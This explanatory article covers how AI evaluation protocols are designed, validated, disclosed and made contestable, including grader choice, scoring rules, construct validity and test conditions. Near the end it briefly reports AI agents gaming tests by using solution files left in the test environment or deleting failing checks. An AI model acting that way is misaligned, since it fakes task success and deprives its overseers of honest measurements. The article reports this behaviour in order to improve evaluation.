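# Public and Contestable Evaluation Protocols for AI Systems

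## What an evaluation protocol is, and what makes it public and contestable

An evaluation protocol is the set of rules for testing an artificial intelligence (AI) system. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union, completed its first joint guidance, *Best Practice*. The guidance defines the protocol as "the full set of operational procedures carried out during an evaluation", such as the choice of items, the format of the prompts, how the evaluator queries the model and how outputs are scored. It leaves aside the interpretation of results. It makes sense to also count the claim drawn from the score as part of the protocol, because a sound score can still be used to justify a claim it does not support.

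A benchmark is narrower than a protocol. It is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI systems. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues) traces the word to land surveying, where it meant a groove that surveyors used as a reference point for heights. A leaderboard is a public ranking of systems by their scores. Usage is not settled, and the network's guidance says "evaluation" where many others say "benchmark". The difference between a benchmark and a protocol matters in practice because two teams can run the same benchmark with different prompts, tools and numbers of attempts, and get different scores for the same model.

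### One item, from question to claim

*Humanity's First Exam* (2026), by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, is a benchmark that researchers at Google built to compare language models from several companies. One item shows a picture of coffee mugs, some of them steaming. The question is how many mugs at the front have no steam, and the right answer is 4.

The test was designed to measure how reliably leading models do things that people find easy, where reliability means giving the right output every time. This reliability is the test's construct, the ability or tendency that its makers set out to measure. Nobody can observe a construct directly, so test makers write items to stand in for it. Construct validity is the degree to which the score is evidence about the construct.

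An item is one question or task. The mug question is one of 544 items, which form 136 families of four, each with a seed question and three close variants. A seed stayed in the test only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four tries, and families were later dropped if fewer than three of four people could solve the seed. The items are therefore easy tasks chosen because some mid-2026 model got them, or something very similar, wrong. This matters for reading the score, because they are not a fair sample of easy tasks in general.

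The next step is elicitation, the use of prompting, tools and tuning to bring out what a model can do. This evaluation uses little of it. The model gets the picture and the question, with no further instructions, web search or means of running code. However, the evaluation does set "reasoning effort", the amount of working a model does before it answers, to the highest level tested, and this setting changes which model ranks first. At high effort, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores 92.4% on the strictest measure and Google's Gemini 4 Neon scores 85.8%. At low effort, Neon's score is about the same, but Astra's drops by at least 18 points, putting it well behind Neon.

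The harness is the software that sends items to a model, collects its answers and scores them. It sends the mug picture to each of 18 models six times and stores six answers from each. It also needs a rule for scoring empty answers and refusals. Kelly and colleagues count both as wrong because, they argue, no model should refuse such harmless questions. Counting refusals as wrong lowers the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 from 67.4% to 63.0% on the strictest measure. The rule is debatable, but a reader who did not know about it would attribute the whole gap to poor visual perception.

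The grader decides whether an answer is right, and can be an answer key, a program, a person or another model. In this test it is Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which receives the question, the model's answer and the reference answer, and returns yes or no. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) says that a grading model should ideally not belong to the same family as a model under test, because models tend to favour output like their own. Several of the 18 models tested here are Geminis. Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model, review the failures, and it flagged only about 3% of the answers marked wrong as possibly right. This is good evidence that the grader was not too harsh, but it doesn't show whether the grader was too lenient, since the check covered only answers that had already failed. There is little room for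 leniency when the answer to a question is "4", but more on the items graded with a written rubric.

Aggregation turns the yeses and noes into a score. Suppose a model gets the mugs right five times out of six and the other three items in the family right every time. Its average is 23 out of 24, or 95.8%. The strictest measure in *Humanity's First Exam* is the chance that four answers to each item, drawn at random from the six, are all correct. For an item with c correct answers, this chance is C(c,4)/C(6,4), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to pick k things out of n. It is 5/15, or one third, for the mugs and 1 for each of the other items. The family's score is the product of the four chances, so one wrong answer in 24 lowers it from 100% to 33.3%.

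Both numbers are correct. Across the whole test, Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on the average and by 29.4 points on the strict measure, and both gaps were calculated from the same stored answers. Carro and colleagues advise evaluators to keep the criterion (here, consistency) separate from the metric (here, the formula), because people who merge the two can no longer ask whether the formula suits the purpose.

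The last part of the protocol is the claim. Kelly and colleagues claim that high accuracy on a single try hides a shortfall in reliability, and their results support this for the items they tested. They would not support the claim that leading models are less reliable than people. Individual human raters answered 90.8% of the final seed questions correctly, but no rater was asked the same question several times, so there is no human figure to compare with the strict measure.

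### Rules, items and results

A test has at least three parts, and its makers can publish or withhold each one separately. The rules are everything in the protocol that the makers can write down without showing the questions: how they chose the items, the settings, the grader's instructions and the scoring formula. The items are the questions and their answers. The results are the scores and the item-level results, which record every answer and its mark.

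The need for secrecy applies mostly to the test items. Language models learn from text collected across the web, and once test items or close copies of them are in the training data (contamination), a high score may reflect memory. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) describes the usual trade-off, in which open benchmarks put transparency and reuse first and closed ones put the secrecy of the test first. Truong, Wang and colleagues point out that closed benchmarks are harder to trust because outsiders cannot check the quality of the items. The rules can still be public when the items are secret. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run a contest in recognising speakers from telephone recordings since August 2020. *The NIST CTS Speaker Recognition Challenge* (2022) sets out the contest's task, metric and protocol in full, while the test recordings come from previously unexposed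 parts of two speech collections.

| Test | Rules | Items | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, a widely used knowledge test that *LLM Olympiad* lists as open | Public | Public | Often totals only |
| Humanity's First Exam, by Kelly and colleagues | Public, including the grader's instructions | 112 public, 432 withheld | Scores public by model and by type of task |
| Speaker recognition, in *The NIST CTS Speaker Recognition Challenge* | Public | From recordings not exposed before | Public leaderboard |

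Canada's AI safety institute has argued for much the same division. It wants evaluators to state a test's intent and method openly and to withhold only what could cause harm or spoil the test, such as data sets on biological weapons or ways around a model's safeguards, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a summary by the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute. Governments have also begun to hold their own test items. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that a new NIST programme will grade models in selected areas on exclusive data.

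Keeping an evaluation's rules secret is more serious than keeping its test items secret. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models in August 2026 and had not released it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration then declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them. If a developer announced that its model had passed, outsiders would not know what passing involved.

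Results attract the least attention of the three, perhaps because a leaderboard looks like full disclosure. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that leaderboards fall far short of it. Newer models score better on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, than older ones did on the original, but readers cannot tell from the totals alone whether the models improved, the test became too easy or the items leaked. Every test run produces responses to individual items that could help answer this, but evaluators usually discard them once they have the average. To show that these responses can be kept, the paper introduces OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items.

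### What contestability adds

Publication allows outsiders to find a fault. It does not oblige anyone to do something about it. A working definition of a contestable test can therefore ask for four things:

1. The people who run the test disclose enough for an outsider to form a specific objection.
2. Someone outside has the right to raise that objection.
3. Someone other than the party under challenge decides it.
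4. An objection that succeeds changes the record.

Suppose a reader looks at the mug picture and counts five mugs without steam. The picture and its answer are among the 112 public items, so the reader can argue that the answer is wrong. For the test to be contestable, the reader would also need somewhere to send the objection and a referee from outside the Google team that wrote the item. If the referee agreed, someone would have to correct the answer and recalculate the scores of all 18 models. The general public cannot raise such objections to the 432 withheld items, though a reviewer with confidential access could. When Kelly and colleagues audited the 251 families that had passed their check with human raters, they removed 115 for ambiguous questions, wrong reference answers, unfaithful variants or trouble with the grader. This was an in-house audit, and in-house auditors share their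 team's blind spots. Most benchmarks get much less care than this one.

This is a working definition, not an established standard. Most of it comes from writing on a different problem, which is what people can do when a computer has decided about their loan or benefits. *Responsible AI Question Bank* (2024) describes contestability in that setting as the ability to challenge AI decisions and to seek redress or review. *Contestable Black Boxes* (2020) ties it to older rights, such as the right to appeal to a court and the right to challenge an election result, and to Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, which covers significant decisions based solely on automated processing. The definition's requirement for an outside referee comes from the appeal court, and its requirement for a changed record comes from redress.

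A more exact source for the demands for disclosure and a right to object is *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), which analysed submissions from people and organisations on a draft set of AI ethics principles in Australia. They asked for clarity about what a person can contest, notice that a decision has been made, an explanation that gives grounds for an objection, and a process that people can use. Most saw contestability as something that happens after a decision, like an appeal. This is probably too late for a benchmark, because by the time an appeal succeeds, the developer has announced the score and newspapers have printed it. *Responsible AI Question Bank* favours building ways to object into a system from the start. For a benchmark, this would mean letting outsiders question the test items before anyone runs them.

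Contestability does not transfer perfectly from decisions to tests. When a lender refuses a loan, the applicant is the obvious person to object, but a faulty benchmark may wrong a developer whose model ranks too low, a rival whose competitor ranks too high, or a hospital that buys a model because of its ranking. It is not clear which of them should have a right to object, or who should pay for the objection.

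Even so, several recent papers call for benchmarks themselves to be open to scrutiny. Eriksson and colleagues conclude from about 110 critical studies that benchmarks should meet the same demands for transparency, fairness and explainability as the AI systems they measure. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) proposes supervised tests under community governance, with peer review of the test items. Zhao and Wei's review of AI in hiring, *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), explicitly calls for contestable benchmarks. Outsiders could challenge the job requirements, labels and metrics, and the documentation for each version would explain how to report an error.

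*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (2026) is the most procedural of these proposals. Every submission includes a package of evidence, which an independent reviewer checks, and another evaluator re-runs 2% of submissions. If the parties disagree, a governance body decides based on the recorded evidence and logs the outcome. This meets the demands for disclosure and, provided the body is independent of the parties, for an outside referee. But the scheme only provides for disputes among the author, the reviewer and the person who did the re-run. A researcher with no role in the process who noticed a wrong answer would have no way to contest it. Logging the outcome is also a weaker remedy than correcting the score.

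### Where common tests come from

The idea that a neutral scorer should give rivals the same test is about forty years old. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) traces it to US research on speech recognition and machine translation, and to Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at DARPA, the US defence department's research agency. Speech research had a poor reputation at the time, and the engineer John Pierce had accused the field of mistaking glamorous theory for performance. Jelinek promoted the "common task framework" from the mid-1980s partly in reply. DARPA provided the money and IBM the data. The framework combined a public set of training data with the right answers attached, a group of enrolled competitors working on the same problem, and a referee who scored their systems on data the competitors had not seen. This meant that nobody had to rely on a competitor's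 own account of how well its system worked.

DARPA and NIST were running speech evaluations of this type by the late 1980s, according to *Academic competitions* (2023). Their best-known descendant, the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), began in 1992 and deals with text. Research groups run their search systems on one shared collection of documents and one set of queries, and NIST handles most of the scoring. No one can read a huge collection to find every document relevant to every query, so NIST pools the top results from each participating system and has human assessors judge only the pool, as *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) describes. Researchers can then reuse the judgements for years, and a collection from 2004 was still in wide use in 2020. However, if a later system finds relevant documents that none of the original participants found, the judgements won't cover them.

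*An Uncommon Task* (2022) notes that TREC's organisers describe it as a conference and not a competition. In its legal search track, they went beyond scoring and involved participants in the research and the assessment. So participants, at least, had some room to argue about the test as well as the results.

### Why common protocols are wanted now

Most of the scores that the public sees today come instead from developers, who select the tests, run them on their own models and announce the results in a blog post on the day of release. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examines the 231 benchmarks that 11 major developers highlighted across 139 model releases in 2025. Of these, 63.2% were highlighted by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in a single release. Developers also presented the same benchmark as evidence of different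 abilities, sometimes from one release to the next. The study covers announcements, not the longer technical documents, so developers may well have more tests in common than they advertise. But the announcements are what most readers see, and readers who use them to compare two new models will often find no common test.

Evaluators who use the same test may run it under different conditions. Epoch AI, which runs many benchmarks itself, reports in *Why benchmarking is hard* that choices at every stage of a run can affect the final score, which makes any two scores hard to compare.

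Benchmark scores now have legal weight in the EU. Eriksson and colleagues point to Article 15 of the AI Act, under which benchmarks are to inform the accuracy and robustness requirements for high-risk systems, and to Article 51 and Annex XIII, which make them part of the decision on whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. A developer whose model is found to pose such a risk takes on extra duties, and so has good reason to ask who wrote the test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

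In January 2026, NIST drafted guidance on automated benchmarks, partly so that evaluation reports could inform decisions about buying AI. The announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, says that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluation "are only beginning to emerge".

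## Choosing what to measure and checking that the test measures it

Suppose that a system solves 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) compares the modest claim that the system can also solve textbook linear algebra questions with the much bolder claim that it has reached the mathematical reasoning of a human expert. The score supports the modest claim fairly well because, the paper argues, the two kinds of problem call for similar techniques. It provides little evidence for the bolder claim, since human reasoning also involves common sense and adaptability. Validity therefore depends on the claim as well as the test, and a benchmark that fails as a measure of reasoning may still be a good measure of something narrower.

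Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) argue in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that a measurement supports an inference only together with some assumptions. If the model has never seen the test items, and the items are a large enough random sample from one population, the score estimates how the model would do on more items from that population. Any claim beyond this needs further assumptions about the construct. They recommend stating the inference, listing the conditions it needs, collecting evidence for and against each condition, and then narrowing the inference to what the evidence supports. This also helps outsiders, who can dispute an assumption only if someone has written it down.

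### Kinds of validity

Content validity is the degree to which a test's questions cover everything the test is meant to measure. AIME, an American school mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its examiners choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model could do well on AIME and still fail at the same kind of problem with larger numbers. External validity is about whether a result holds in other settings, for example whether a model that solves olympiad problems can also solve textbook problems in a different format.

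A test has criterion validity if its scores agree with a separately measured outcome that people accept as the standard. When the outcome comes later, this is usually called predictive validity. A coding benchmark would have predictive validity if the models with higher scores went on to write more code that a company's engineers accepted.

Evaluators can check convergent and discriminant validity by comparing tests with one another. Two benchmarks of refusal, the tendency to turn down harmful requests, should rank models in a similar order (convergent validity). Scores on a reasoning benchmark should correlate more strongly with scores on another reasoning benchmark than with scores on a factual knowledge benchmark (discriminant validity). Otherwise, the scores are not evidence that reasoning and knowledge are separate abilities in these systems.

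Psychologists developed these ideas for personality and intelligence tests, and do not all classify them the same way. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) treats content, criterion, convergent and discriminant evidence as parts of the case for construct validity, while Salaudeen and colleagues keep several of them separate. The difference matters little in practice because the questions are the same under either scheme.

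### What benchmark makers do

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, checked how often the makers of language model benchmarks ask such questions. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model, GPT-4o mini, screened those down to 522. From these, 29 expert reviewers chose the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each paper, the reviewers answered a fixed set of questions about what the benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks and scoring, and the paper's claims.

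Most of the papers (78.2%) define what they measure, but 47.8% of those definitions are contested, meaning the term has many possible definitions or no clear one. The counts in the appendix (225 contested and 203 widely agreed) suggest that the true share is slightly over half. Benchmarks often take their items from whatever data was easy to get (convenience sampling). This was the only method in 12.3% of the benchmarks and one of several in another 27.0%. Only 16.0% of the papers use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

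Just over half of the reviewed papers (53.4%) offer some evidence that their benchmark is valid. This is a lenient standard, because the reviewers also counted papers that merely suggested their design captured users' intentions better. A paper that offers no evidence may still describe a valid test, though.

Two reviewers separately coded a random 46 of the review's papers, and their agreement was modest. The average Brennan–Prediger kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.524. For a yes/no question, this kappa equals 2P − 1, where P is the share of papers on which the reviewers agree, so 0.524 corresponds to agreement on about 76% of papers, compared with 50% from guessing. Differences of a few points between the review's figures therefore mean little, but the low rate of statistical testing is too far from 50% to be explained by coding errors. The review also leaves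 out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, including some of the most influential.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to benchmark makers:

1. Define the phenomenon precisely, say what the definition leaves out, and measure its components separately.
2. Measure only that phenomenon, and control for other skills such as following a strict output format.
3. Choose items that represent the whole range of possible tasks.
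4. When reusing older data, report its limitations and compare results on the old and new versions.
5. Prepare for contamination by testing for it and keeping some items back.
6. Use statistical methods to compare models.
7. Analyse the errors, and check whether they come from the phenomenon or from something else.
8. Justify the benchmark's construct validity, including the choice of tasks and metrics.

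Bean and colleagues apply the list to GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems. Its makers wrote new problems, defined them clearly and reported results over several runs. They noted that arithmetic slips could distort a test of reasoning and gave their own model a calculator, but they did not make the calculator part of the benchmark, so other teams could test without one. They did no error analysis. Models later did markedly worse on new problems of the same type, probably because of contamination. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of school mathematics problems, but that its link to "logical reasoning" needs more explanation.

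Most of these recommendations are for better design and documentation, and a team can follow them in good faith and still measure the wrong thing. The eighth recommendation also includes a comparison with other benchmarks, which is harder to satisfy through documentation alone because it requires scores from many models on many tests.

### Reading validity from correlations

The usual tool for this comparison is the latent factor model, which psychologists use for human abilities. In its simplest form:

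score = loading × ability + error

The ability is the construct, and the loading is how strongly the benchmark score depends on it. The error is everything peculiar to that benchmark, such as confusing wording or a wrong answer key. With several benchmarks and abilities, the equation becomes **x** = L**f** + **e**, where **x** lists a model's scores, **f** its abilities and **e** the errors, and L is a table of loadings.

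If every score is on a standard scale, the correlation between two benchmarks that draw on the same ability is the product of their loadings. If each draws on a different ability, that product is multiplied by the correlation between the two abilities. The table below gives an invented example in which the two abilities, mathematics and reading, correlate at 0.5.

| | Maths A | Maths B | Maths C | Reading A | Reading B |
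|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths A | 1 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Maths B | 0.72 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Maths C | 0.36 | 0.32 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Reading A | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 1 | 0.63 |
| Reading B | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 1 |

Maths A and Maths B have loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 on mathematics, so they correlate at 0.72, which is convergent evidence. Their correlations with the two reading tests are between 0.28 and 0.41, which is discriminant evidence. Maths C is mislabelled. It correlates weakly with the other mathematics tests and strongly with the reading tests, as might happen if its problems were long stories that required only simple arithmetic.

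The example works because the two abilities are fairly distinct. If they correlated at 0.95, Maths A would correlate more strongly with Reading A (0.77) than with Maths B, and the scores could not show that mathematics and reading were different abilities.

Real benchmarks have both problems. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by what their makers say they measure. It dropped eight for saturation or formatting problems and compared how the other 48 ranked the models. Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as they agreed with each other. Rankings from safety benchmarks with the same label, such as refusal or bias, were often close to unrelated, and some were negatively correlated.

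The closest real case to Maths C is BBQ, a benchmark of social bias. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model may answer "John", but so may a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ-accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). This matters outside research because BBQ-accuracy is often the only bias score that companies report when they release a model.

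The method of testing can also affect a benchmark's results more than the construct it is meant to measure. In the same study, two benchmarks were more likely to agree if they shared a scoring format than if they shared a label (standardised effects of 0.275 and 0.138). Benchmarks graded by a language model clustered together, and one multiple-choice test of refusal grouped with other multiple-choice tests rather than with the other refusal tests. Two safety benchmarks may therefore appear to agree partly because they are graded in similar ways.

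*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) supports the same conclusion with fewer models. It tested 13 models on harm benchmarks and compared the correlations between different benchmarks of the same harm with those between different harms on the same benchmark. The same-harm correlations were higher in only four of ten harm categories.

Weak agreement does not prove that a safety benchmark is bad, because some constructs combine things that need not go together, as Desai and colleagues point out. The Apgar score for newborns, for example, adds up five signs that need not correlate, and doctors still find the total useful. Bias may be similar, since a model can be fair about gender and unfair about age. But if that explains the weak correlations, a developer cannot report the score from one bias benchmark as "bias".

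### One general ability, or just bigger and newer models?

The strong agreement among capability benchmarks has at least two possible explanations. Models may have a general ability that helps on every test, or bigger and newer models may be better at everything for many separate reasons. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), an Oxford master's thesis released as a paper in February 2026, tries to take model size into account. It uses the results of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark whose tasks range from detecting sarcasm to tracking shuffled objects.

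An ordinary factor model found one dominant factor, which explained 72% of the variance that the tasks share. This factor rose with an AI model's size, measured by its number of parameters (R² = 0.474). Kearns suspected that the factor reflected size rather than an ability, and built a "structured capabilities model" that allows size to influence each ability directly. It also replaces the straight line between ability and score with an S-shaped curve that starts at the score an AI model would get by guessing. In this version, the largest factor explains 41% of the shared variance, and the next two explain 36% and 14%. The three factors are also easier to interpret. One is associated with counting and simple parsing, one with tasks that need some feel for meaning, and one with following a situation through many steps.

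Kearns credits the inclusion of size with showing that the dominant factor was an illusion, but the thesis's own results make this doubtful. A version with the S-shaped curve but without size produced nearly the same factors, at 41%, 37% and 14%, so the curve seems mostly responsible for the dominant factor's disappearance. Including size did improve the balance between fit and complexity on two standard criteria, though the version without it fitted the data slightly better.

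Kearns also tested prediction by hiding one task at a time, fitting each method on the models with the lowest 80% of scores and predicting the rest. The structured model's average squared error was 1.156, against 1.473 for the best existing method, and it did better on 12 of the 19 tasks. However, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and one task, on temporal sequences, accounts for about 70% of the net gain. The thesis shows a way to test whether a benchmark measures more than model size, but it does not establish that these three abilities exist, and all of its tasks are multiple-choice questions from one benchmark.

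Companies rarely publish the number of parameters in their most advanced commercial models. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used release dates instead. It analysed 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks, taken from the testing firm Artificial Analysis's leaderboard on 6 July 2026. Here too one factor dominated, and release date explained about half of its variation (R² = 0.505). A leaderboard that compares models released many months apart therefore largely ranks them by age. A buyer learns more from comparing models released at about the same time.

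### Do scores predict real work?

Four of the benchmarks in Zhu's data are stand-ins for paid work, including GDPval, a set of professional tasks, and Terminal-Bench, in which models complete tasks using a computer's command line. If these four measure something that academic tests miss, they should form a separate factor, but they did not do so under the rule Zhu had fixed in advance.

Zhu then hid each work benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. The plain average of the others explained 77% of the variance across models, and a three-factor version explained 81%. This improvement was statistically clear with the simple linear methods that fitted best, but it reversed with decision-tree methods. It also appeared on the eight academic benchmarks, so it is not specific to work benchmarks. The 77% is more useful to a buyer than the improvement. Most of the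 variation in models' scores on a work benchmark can be predicted from their averages on other tests, although those tests included the remaining work benchmarks.

These results all concern how well scores on one benchmark predict scores on another. Zhu says they leave open whether the scores predict performance on independently assessed, natural professional tasks. Zhu also describes a study by Wan and colleagues that built benchmarks for particular occupations. In most comparisons, these predicted GDPval scores at least as well as general benchmarks did. The study covered only ten models, and it has the same limit because GDPval is itself a benchmark.

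Few benchmark papers compare their results with results from a more realistic setting. Bean and colleagues report that 31.2% make such a comparison, but the breakdown in their appendix shows that only 23 papers did so directly. In 119 papers, the reviewers judged the benchmark itself to be realistic. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks use complete real-world tasks.

Some evidence supports a weaker kind of prediction. Salaudeen and colleagues cite research showing that a new training method that raises scores on several benchmarks also tends to help on new real-world tasks. This gives researchers a reason to trust benchmarks when they choose between methods. It doesn't let a hospital predict how many mistakes a given model will make on its wards, and they also cite evidence that models with good benchmark results are not always reliable in use.

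### Can a ranking do without a construct?

Some researchers would say that much of this worry is unnecessary, because a benchmark has done its job if it ranks systems correctly, whatever quality it ranks them by. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt makes the best case for this view in *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. His evidence comes from image recognition, where models that did better on ImageNet, the field's main benchmark in the 2010s, also did better on many other datasets. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset that matched ImageNet in size but was otherwise as different from it as they could make it. When they trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, the ranking was the same. The accuracies did not carry over, even between similar datasets. Hardt concludes that rankings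 are the main scientific product of benchmarks.

This is strong evidence for the period it covers, and it required no theory of what "image recognition" is. But Hardt does not extend it to language models. The designs in the ImageNot experiment all learned from the same training data, while language models learn from different and mostly undisclosed collections of text, and a weaker model can come out ahead because its developer prepared it better for the test. Language model benchmarks also often combine many tasks into one ranking. Hardt compares this to an election in which each task is a voter, and notes that adding weak models can change the order of the best ones.

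Hardt proposes correcting for unequal preparation by giving every model the same practice on the task before testing it. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) tries a form of this that needs no separate training data. GSM8K and MathQA, another mathematics benchmark, ranked models quite differently before the practice and much more similarly after it. Two benchmarks of the same skill can therefore disagree because of how the models were prepared, even if both measure the skill well. However, this method requires training the model, which outsiders often cannot do with commercial systems.

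The choice of items is harder to fix. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) measured how models' ranks moved when the mix of items in a benchmark changed. The leaderboard could keep its overall shape, but in more than half of the comparisons the shift in a model's ranks was statistically significant. Similarly, *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* found that the safest and least safe models kept their places fairly well under different scoring set-ups, while the models in the middle moved around. A buyer who has already ruled out the worst models is probably choosing among those in the middle. To decide which mix of items is right, the benchmark's makers need some account of the construct they are trying to measure.

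A stable ranking is not enough either. If BBQ ranks models mostly by reasoning ability, its ranking could repeat perfectly across runs and still mislead anyone using it to find the least biased model.

Regulators generally need thresholds, which rankings do not provide. The EU's AI Act bases its systemic-risk category on "high impact capabilities", and whether a model has these does not depend on its rank. Even the worst of ten strong models may be harmful. Hardt's own evidence makes thresholds harder to set, because if accuracies do not carry over between similar datasets, a cut-off of 80% on one test has no fixed meaning on another. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) warns that a system could win approval with a high score on a poor test and have quite different capabilities and risks from those the score implies.

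A defender of the practical view could reply that regulators who know the score above which models start to cause harm can set a threshold there without a theory of what the test measures. This works where outcomes are frequent and easy to observe, as in weather forecasting, where a forecast can be checked the next day. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that even there, an official choosing a forecasting model needs scores that reflect the consequences of the decisions people make with it. Rare disasters provide few outcomes to check against, so a regulator has little to rely on except an argument about the construct, namely that the test captures the dangerous ability.

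### Whose judgement the answer key records

Such an argument assumes that there is a right answer to score against. A sum has one, but for a contested construct such as harmlessness (Bean and colleagues' example), somebody has to decide what counts as harm, and the answer key then presents that decision as a fact. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) calls this the naturalisation of "ground truths", engineers' term for the labels in an answer key.

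Branford and Kraft's main example is RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark of hateful and offensive language scored by an automated tool called Perspective API. The tool has known biases, but evaluators have built the benchmark into larger test suites for responsible AI, and the tool's judgements have become the accepted standard for toxicity. A developer who trains a model to do well on the benchmark is training it to fit the tool's judgements. Branford and Kraft also note that Perspective was due to close, so later evaluators would be unable to score new models in the same way.

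Factual tests can have a narrower version of the problem. Branford and Kraft cite an analysis of 20 question-answering benchmarks, several of which had too many questions about men and Western places. Each answer may be correct, but the choice of questions reflects one group's view of which facts matter.

A scoring formula can also build in an answer to a moral question. DecodingTrust-Fair asks a model to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year from a list of attributes, including race, gender, age and education, and penalises the model if its answers differ between groups. Desai and colleagues suggest that a model may score worse because it knows more about historical inequality. Whether such a model is unfair or merely accurate depends on what one means by fairness, and the scores cannot resolve disagreement about that.

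Branford and Kraft overstate the problem when they say that the lack of validity evidence makes many benchmarks "largely useless". The review they rely on, by Bean and colleagues, recorded whether papers reported validity evidence but did not test whether the benchmarks were valid. The criticism also does not imply that contested constructs should go untested. Developers have to decide what their models will refuse to say whether or not a test exists, and without one they would make that decision out of public view.

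Bean and colleagues ask benchmark makers to describe who the raters were, check for meaningful differences between groups of raters, and use metrics that keep the spread of opinion instead of reducing it to one label. If 60 of 100 raters find a reply harmful, the published record should show that split. An outsider could then object to the choice of raters or to the rule for combining their votes, and recalculate the scores under a different rule.

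## Fixing the test conditions

For two laboratories to get the same score for the same model, apart from random variation, the specification has to fix at least the following conditions.

| Condition | What to state |
|---|---|
| Model version | The exact release, the company that serves it and any known serving details |
| Prompt format | All the text around the item, including instructions and worked examples |
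| Sampling settings | Temperature and any other controls on randomness |
| Reasoning and token budget | The effort setting, and the most text the model may produce |
| Tools | Whether the model has a calculator, a means of running code or web access |
| Scaffold | The software that lets the model use tools and work in many steps, with its version |
| Attempts | The number of tries at each item, and the rule for combining them |
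| Refusals and crashes | Whether each counts as wrong, leads to a new try or drops out |
| Grader | The answer key, program, person or model that marks the answers, with its version and instructions |

### How the conditions move scores

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that two providers may serve a model under the same name but with materially different capabilities. One provider may store the model's parameters at lower precision to save money (quantisation), or accept only shorter inputs. The network advises evaluators to compare their results on a small exploratory set with published scores, but suggests using only two to five items. A model that gets 80% of items right on average will get three or fewer out of five about 26% of the time by chance. The check can therefore detect a badly broken set-up but not a mildly degraded model.

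The wording of a prompt can affect test results even when the meaning stays the same. In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers at Princeton University report more than 500 benchmark runs of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They tested the models as agents, which use tools to carry out a task in many steps. The agents often coped well with real technical faults, such as a service that timed out, but could fail when someone reworded the request.

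Temperature controls how much chance affects a model's choice of each word. Even at temperature zero, where the model should in principle give the same answer every time, its answers vary, partly because providers process requests in batches, which can slightly change the calculations. METR (2024), a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, also saw large differences between runs of identical agents at temperature zero. Evaluators therefore need repeated runs even if they fix the temperature.

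Reasoning effort can change which model ranks first, as it did on Humanity's First Exam. It is also hard to equalise, because each developer defines its own "high" setting. A limit on tokens, the pieces of words that models read and write, is more exact, but developers split text into tokens differently. A dollar limit means the same thing to every buyer, but it covers more computing when prices fall.

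Access to tools can change what a test measures. A model with web access may look up the answers, and agents have found other shortcuts, such as using solution files left in the test environment or deleting failing checks. The scaffold also affects scores. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing the scaffold moved scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Successive generations of models often differ by that much.

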